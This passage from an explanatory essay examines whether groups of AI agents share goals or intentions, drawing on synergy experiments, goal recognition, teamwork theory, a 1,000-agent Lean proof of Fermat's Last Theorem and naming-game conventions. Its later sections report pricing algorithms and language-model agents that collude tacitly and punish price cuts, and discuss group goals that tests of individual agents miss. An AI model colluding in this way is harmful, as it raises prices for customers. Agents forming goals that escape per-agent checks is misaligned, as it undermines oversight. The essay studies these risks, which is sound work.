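where I measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another, and the sum covers all ten players. Suppose the current error completely settles whether the next one will be relatively high or low, which is worth 1 bit. If each guess alone provides 0.05 bits, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which suggests synergy. If each provides 0.2 bits, the score is 1 − 2 = −1. This doesn't rule out synergy, though. If the ten guesses all provide the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times.

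Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test at the 5% level, whereas about 5% should pass by chance if there were no synergy. The evidence therefore comes from pooling the groups. Their combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, and the typical score, after a correction for bias, was above zero with each prompt.

The pooled result is hard to interpret. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, 3.3% of groups passed, almost the same share, but pooling them gave no evidence of synergy (p = 1). Combined p-values can depend heavily on a few extreme groups, so a significant result may not describe most groups. Groups using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found the hidden number 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the prompt, yet their combined p-values weren't significant either.

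Another test gave stronger results for individual groups. It checks whether two players' current guesses together predict their next guesses in a way that neither guess does alone. About 32% of the GPT-4.1 groups passed overall. The share was 44% with characters alone, 37% with the plain prompt, and 18% with the prompt about considering the others.

Stable coordination showed the opposite pattern. Riedl measured how well three players' current guesses together predicted the group's next error. This measure was indistinguishable from zero with the plain prompt and with characters alone, and clearly above zero only when players were instructed to consider what others might do. In those groups, adding the third player's guess to those of the most informative pair barely improved the prediction, so Riedl attributes the stability to alignment between pairs of players rather than to more complex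 patterns.

Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts, so the more stable groups weren't clearly better at the game. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to do better. This makes sense if players have to aim at the same total while making different guesses.

Some players using another model, Qwen3, kept repeating themselves because they treated the puzzle as if they were solving it alone. A typical player reasoned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, so no whole number could be right, without considering that the other players might have changed their guesses.

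Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collective goal. The two people on the pavement provide synergistic information about whether they will collide, but neither is trying to collide. Two people who push a stalled car at exactly the same moments are pushing it together, even though they provide only redundant information about when it moves.

The prompts in the guessing game stated the goal, so it was known from the start. Riedl then chose the group's error as the outcome to measure. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory doesn't determine which parts, outcome or timescale to use. They also advise researchers to rule out shared cues, such as the feedback that all ten players hear, and warn that synergy in observed behaviour doesn't show what caused it. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the last prompt probably caused the extra stability. But that prompt told the players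 to complement each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether groups coordinate this way when nobody tells them to.

*Superminds Test* (2026) found that a large online society of AI agents answered questions less accurately than leading models did alone. This is evidence against collective intelligence, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked a shared goal, because a group can share a goal and be bad at achieving it.

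### Working out who is on which team

All these tests start with a group that has already been identified, but often we don't know who is acting with whom. For example, two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings might be surveying the area together, preparing a joint attack, or doing unrelated tasks. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) try to infer both the teams and their goals from observed moves.

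The researchers trained a neural network to play a block-stacking game as a member of any team with any goal. To assess a hypothesis, such as "agents 1 and 2 are trying to put block A on block B", they calculate how likely the network would have been to make the observed moves if the hypothesis were true. Suppose two successive moves have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 under one hypothesis, and 0.6 and 0.01 under another. The products are 0.3 and 0.006, so the moves are 50 times as likely under the first hypothesis. In practice, the researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities, which produces the same ranking.

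In the experiment, two teams of two agents were each building a tower of two to four blocks. There were six ways to divide the agents between the teams and 1,092 possible goals for each team, which makes 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses. The method scores each team's goals separately and discards combinations that can no longer score highest, so it avoids listing most of these hypotheses.

By the end of every run, the top-ranked hypothesis had the right teams and goals, even when the agents moved at random in about a fifth of the steps. The test included only five runs at each of four levels of randomness. The method identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but took 6.4 to 7.2 steps to get the goals right as well. Since the runs lasted only 7.0 to 8.4 steps on average, the towers must have been nearly finished by then.

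The method also assumes much of what philosophers disagree about. The observer starts from the assumption that there are two teams of two, each with a goal from a list, so it can't conclude that the four agents have nothing to do with one another. It would sort four strangers on Fifth Avenue into pairs. Each team also had its own set of blocks, which probably made the teams easier to tell apart. Thomas and colleagues say that future work should test the method with shared resources, larger teams and observers who can't see everything.

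Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, found that an observer who chose what information to gather recognised a hidden goal better than a passive observer did. The goal belonged to a single actor, but the same strategy might help with teams.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

More than one goal will usually fit the evidence, however good it is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random works as well as any other strategy, so a mouse looking for cheese could behave just like one that doesn't care about it.

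Inferring a mouse's goal from its behaviour is harder when there is a second mouse. Suppose both are competing for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walks away may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To infer each mouse's goal, an observer has to consider what that mouse expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable.

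The pollution model has the same problem in a simple form. A country that pollutes 1 when the total is 2 might have A = 4, B = 1 and D = 0.5. But it might also have A = 2, B = 1 and D = 0, in which case it doesn't care about total pollution. An intervention elsewhere can separate these hypotheses. If the total falls to 1.5, the first country will pollute 1.25, while the second will still pollute 1. But no intervention can reveal every difference. Multiplying A, B and D by ten, for example, never changes how much the country pollutes.

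Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness aren't objective, because they show only how well a particular model fits a system. Looking inside the system may not reveal its goals either. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other networks to tell from the internal settings which task each had learned. The second set of networks did no better than chance. The experiment was small and its methods were crude, so it doesn't rule out finding a system's goals by examining its workings.

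Jørgensen and colleagues could accept much of this, since they too attribute a goal to a group only because doing so predicts its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar point about termites. It might be unreasonable to think a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony could still predict its behaviour well. A government that wants to know how a country will respond to a tax may likewise need only a goal that predicts the country's behaviour.

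Prediction is less useful for deciding whether people are acting together. Suppose the ten companies fishing a lake all cut their catches whenever stocks fall. A model that treats them as a single owner who wants the stocks to recover might predict this very well, whether the companies are keeping an agreement, obeying a quota, or each finding that scarce fish cost too much to catch. On the Collective Goal Account, whether they are acting together depends on what coordinates their actions. The regulator could find out more by lifting the quota for a season, or by paying one company's extra costs and seeing whether it still held back.

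## AI agents working together

The regulator has to work out from the outside what coordinates the fishing companies. A team of AI systems usually leaves more evidence, because somebody wrote its instructions and can keep its messages. In some early teams, the programmers built in a definition of shared intention.

### Programs built on shared intention

In *Teamwork* (1991), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque start with the *persistent goal* of a single program. A program has a persistent goal if it believes that an outcome hasn't happened yet, wants it to happen, and keeps wanting it until it believes that the outcome has happened, that it never will, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

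Suppose two search robots each have the persistent goal that somebody finds a lost hiker. The first robot finds her, so it has nothing left to do and drives home. The second doesn't know she has been found and searches all night. Each has kept to its own goal, but they have worked badly as a team.

Cohen and Levesque's remedy is a *joint persistent goal*. Two agents have one if:

- they mutually believe that the outcome hasn't come about yet;
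- they mutually believe that they both want it; and
- until they mutually believe that the outcome has come about, can't come about or no longer matters, they mutually believe that each of them either still pursues it or has privately discovered one of these things and aims to let the other know.

Mutual belief has the same layers as common knowledge, but the beliefs can be false. On this definition, the first robot can't just go home, because it now has the goal of telling the second. It doesn't need the second robot's agreement to stop, though on Gilbert's theory it might. This is closer to the view of Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's readers, who thought that walkers on Fifth Avenue should say they are leaving but needn't ask permission.

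Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) shows why programmers wanted a general rule for coordination. Tambe's group had built simulated helicopter pilots and written a separate coordination rule for each situation they foresaw. On one mission, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Tambe's later program, STEAM, used joint goals instead, so the pilots could tell each other that a goal was out of reach and take over a lost member's role. STEAM also weighed the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk of staying silent.

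A joint persistent goal determines when teammates may stop, but not who does what. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus address the division of labour in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). Suppose two robots restock a shop. Roughly, they have a full *SharedPlan* if they mutually believe that each intends that they restock it, agree on a recipe of steps, and have assigned every step to a robot that intends to do it and has a plan for how. The robot that fetches the crates needn't know how the other arranges the tins. But it has to intend *that* the other succeed, which gives it a reason not to leave crates in the aisle where the other is working. Groups usually have only a partial SharedPlan, with gaps in the recipe and a commitment to fill them.

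This is close to Bratman's account, in a form precise enough to program. If programs keep such records and act on them, there are good grounds for saying they share an intention, provided we identify shared intentions by their function, as Bratman does. But Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's argument that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions, and that corporations have them only in an "as-if" sense. The same reasoning would apply to a program that isn't conscious.

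*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes factory systems that keep working towards an objective after the customer has cancelled the order. It proposes a shared store in which each system registers what it intends to do. In a simulated demonstration, a scheduler registered a batch that would draw about 92% of peak load from 14:00 to 16:00, and an energy manager registered a cap of 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. A monitoring program detected the conflict before the batch ran and suggested delaying it until 17:00. The scheduler and the energy manager each have their own intention rather than a shared one, and the monitoring program checks for conflicts between them.

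### A thousand agents and one theorem

Teams of language-model agents mostly get their instructions in ordinary English. In a common design, a lead agent plans the work and assigns the parts. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a research tool in which a lead agent chooses a search strategy and sub-agents search in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes an arrangement in which the worker is in charge. A cheaper model does the job and gets guidance from a stronger one about once per task.

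*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team. Anthropic asked 1,000 agents, all running an early version of that model, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

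The agents received 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem and 59 milestones towards it. They also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. One agent was the lead, with instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were helpers, with instructions to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all of them could write to a shared database and submit proofs to a shared set of files. Anthropic gave them no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

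A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes what happened next. Within ten minutes, the lead had set up five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It assigned the statements to groups of 16 or 17 agents. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements, and helpers had judged 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead set those 47 aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. The team then returned to the hard ones, and helpers increasingly created subtasks and took them on without waiting for the lead.

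The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

At first the lead held the plan, much as a choreographer does. By the end, probably no single agent had all 2,418 subtasks in view, and the nearest thing to a complete plan was in the database. But agents had written that plan and were following it, whereas nobody had the speed of the subway passengers in mind. Axiom Math used a similarly loose hierarchy when its agents translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into Lean. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, one of the company's staff told Mehta that the agents "were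 finding tasks for themselves".

We can fairly say that the 1,000 agents proved the theorem together. The lead's assignments and the database coordinated their work in a way that would normally produce a proof, so the proof was a collective goal in Butterfill and Sinigaglia's sense. The agents also conformed to a common plan because of that plan, as Salomone-Sehr requires. They differed from his vain dancers because they had the full list of statements and took on unassigned work.

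The case for a shared intention is weaker. Splitting up a task that is too big for a colleague looks like the help that Bratman expects of partners, but Martin and colleagues don't report whether the agents had intentions about one another's intentions. Some of the team's persistence also came from outside, because the software that managed the agents sent the lead 19 automatic reminders during the run of how much time was left, each encouraging it to keep going. People who share an intention sometimes need reminders too, but part of the role of an intention is to keep them committed to a plan.

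The team arguably meets List and Pettit's standards for a group agent, because it redirected its efforts according to a database of what it had proved and what it still had to prove. It probably didn't have a mind of its own in Pettit's sense, because it lasted little more than a day and its goal was the one Anthropic had given every member.

Other large groups of agents work less like a team. On the website Left to Solve, hundreds of agents run by different people pick open mathematical problems from a common pool. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that the site listed 2,616 solved problems four days after it opened, although some proofs answered incorrectly stated questions. "The agents solved 2,616 problems" can be true because individual agents solved different problems. In contrast, "The agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem"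 can only mean that they proved it together, since no single agent did.

### One model, many copies

All 1,000 agents were copies of one model, so perhaps there was just one agent running in 1,000 places. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) warns against assuming that each running copy is a separate individual. Pando is a grove of aspens in Utah whose thousands of trunks grow from one root system, so whether it is a forest or one tree depends on whether we count trunks or root systems. If the model is the individual and its copies are like the trunks, a goal that every copy has is simply the model's goal.

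But giving copies the same instruction doesn't always give them the same goal. If two copies play chess against each other and both are told "Win this game", they have incompatible goals. Even copies that aim at the same outcome may not be acting together, like the two villagers who shot the same bear without knowing of each other. On the Collective Goal Account, something also has to coordinate their actions.

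A common model and a common goal were not enough for the agents in Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem. They were all copies of Claude working on the same theorem, but Anthropic reports that the attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Dozens of agents succeeded in August 2026, after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform on which they could see how each statement depended on others and which ones to try next. Prove2Me also made proofs faster to check and existing results easier to find, so better coordination may not fully explain the success.

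The copies also disagreed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one agent estimating that a lemma would take days, and a second agent finding that the lemma's proof depended on a result the project had estimated would take months. In another case, an agent dropped its planned route after another agent pointed out a mistake. These agents had different tasks and information, and their differing views were useful to the project.

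Individual agents also seem to have kept track of the common goal. On the fifth day, the platform marked a major theorem as proved, and three agents noticed within 25 seconds of each other. One wrote that this was "the milestone the whole day was about", although it was only one of dozens of agents. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they may not be typical. Still, the episode resembles a joint persistent goal, except that the agents learned of the success from a noticeboard rather than from a teammate with a duty to tell them.

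Being copies can help agents coordinate. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that equally rational players who know they reason alike should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the fishing example, each copy could reason that the other will make the same decision it does. Since both do better if both hold back than if both overfish, both should hold back. They could do this without any message or agreement.

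This works only when it is best for everyone to do the same thing. It would not have helped Riedl's ten guessers, who had to choose different numbers. To divide up a job, identical agents need something that makes them act differently, such as a lead agent that gives them different tasks.

### Can a person and an AI system act jointly?

During the successful run on Prove2Me, people wrote no mathematics except a one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. If the agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem together, did Peng prove it with them?

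Anna Strasser defends the possibility of such joint action in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?* (2015). She argues that playing an active part in a collective action takes different abilities from being a fully intentional agent on one's own, so an artificial system might be able to take part without being such an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* already describes people and Claude as collaborating "in service of goals shared by a team", with people setting the strategy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this description because it sells the tools for such collaboration.

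Evans, Robbins and Bryson object to calling AI systems collaborators in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaborators are agents of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility, whereas an AI system is a product that a company designed for its own purposes. In their view, treating it as a peer misdescribes it and may obscure whose interests it serves.

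The point about whose interests an AI system serves is a good one, but joint action doesn't generally require equal status. A captain and her crew sail to Nova Scotia together even though she gives the orders. Similarly, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2018) thinks self-driving cars and military robots can exercise some agency, but as subordinate partners in collaborations that people lead, so responsibility generally lies with the people. Peng's role would fit this description.

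Accounts of joint action differ on whether a person and an AI system can act together. Someone who closes her laptop halfway through a task doesn't seem to owe the AI system on it an explanation, so she probably has no joint commitment with it in Gilbert's sense. The Collective Goal Account doesn't require obligations, but it applies only to actions. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros deny that current language models are agents, because they think an agent's norms must come from its own conditions of existence, as a living thing's do. On that view, a language model's output is more like the climbers' fall when they fainted than like one person's share of a walk, so a person couldn't act jointly with Claude, although two ants could act jointly with each other. Anyone who looks instead for behaviour that adjusts reliably towards an outcome will conclude that a person and Claude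 can act jointly.

### Conventions among language models

Groups of AI systems can also coordinate without being given a plan. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, such as a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds, typically five, and didn't know it belonged to a population.

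If both agents pick at random from ten names, they match a tenth of the time, so the average score is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. An agent does better by repeating names that have recently worked. As agents did this, names with a small lead became more common, and the populations settled on one name. After that, an agent that picks a different name on its own loses 50 points instead of gaining 100.

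The researchers also found that a population could strongly favour certain names even when its members, tested alone, showed no preference. A small but large enough group of agents that always used a new name could convert the rest.

Barrie and Törnberg replied in *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025) that the models recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Ashery and colleagues answered that training data can influence such experiments, but that this doesn't rule out real group dynamics. Even if an agent knew that these games end in agreement, it couldn't infer from that alone which letter its next partner would choose.

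Either way, each agent's goal was to match its current partner. No agent could have aimed for a population-wide convention, because the agents didn't know there was a population. Salomone-Sehr could still call the convention a common plan, like the greetings that spread without a designer, while someone who follows Ludwig would see only a self-sustaining habit. It would be misleading to say that the population wanted the letter it settled on, since nothing suggests it would have tried to restore that letter if another had replaced it.

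### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing programs are a more worrying case, because customers pay more when the programs collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm tried different prices and learned which ones earned the most over time. The algorithms could see past prices but couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude.

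The researchers measured the results with the ratio

(π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the firms priced like a single monopolist. If competition would earn each firm £100 and monopoly £200, firms that earned £185 would score 0.85. The algorithms typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its rival cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels often keep their members from lowering prices.

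Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, offer a less sinister explanation for apparent collusion. They studied algorithms that buy and sell stored electricity and found that it can result from too little exploration. An algorithm that stops experimenting early may never learn that undercutting competitors is profitable.

The two explanations support different descriptions of what the algorithms are doing. If each keeps its price high because the other is ready to punish a cut, their actions are coordinated in a way that normally produces high prices, so high prices are plausibly a collective goal. If the algorithms have just stopped exploring, they are stuck in similar habits. Neither case requires a shared intention, or anything like the agreement that American courts look for in antitrust cases.

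In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without long training or being told to collude. Small changes to seemingly harmless wording in the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. They also found that the agents' concern about starting a price war contributed to the result, which suggests that the agents were at least taking each other's reactions into account.

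### Goals that no member has

Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI systems could together form an agent with goals none of them has. The systems wouldn't have to be hostile or even very capable for this to happen. If it did, a developer could check every system separately, find nothing wrong, and still release a group that worked towards a goal nobody had chosen.

The naming game shows that tests of individual agents can miss a tendency of the group. But a tendency to settle on a certain letter isn't a goal, and each pricing agent already pursues high profits, so neither experiment is a clear example of what Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind. A clearer example would be a group that kept restoring some outcome after outsiders disrupted it, even though no member was trying to bring that outcome about.

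A register of intentions like Markaj and colleagues' wouldn't reveal such a goal, because no system would have declared it. They hope to add a way to infer intentions from what systems do and compare these with the declared ones. To detect a goal that belongs only to the group, this method would have to examine the systems' actions together as well as individually.
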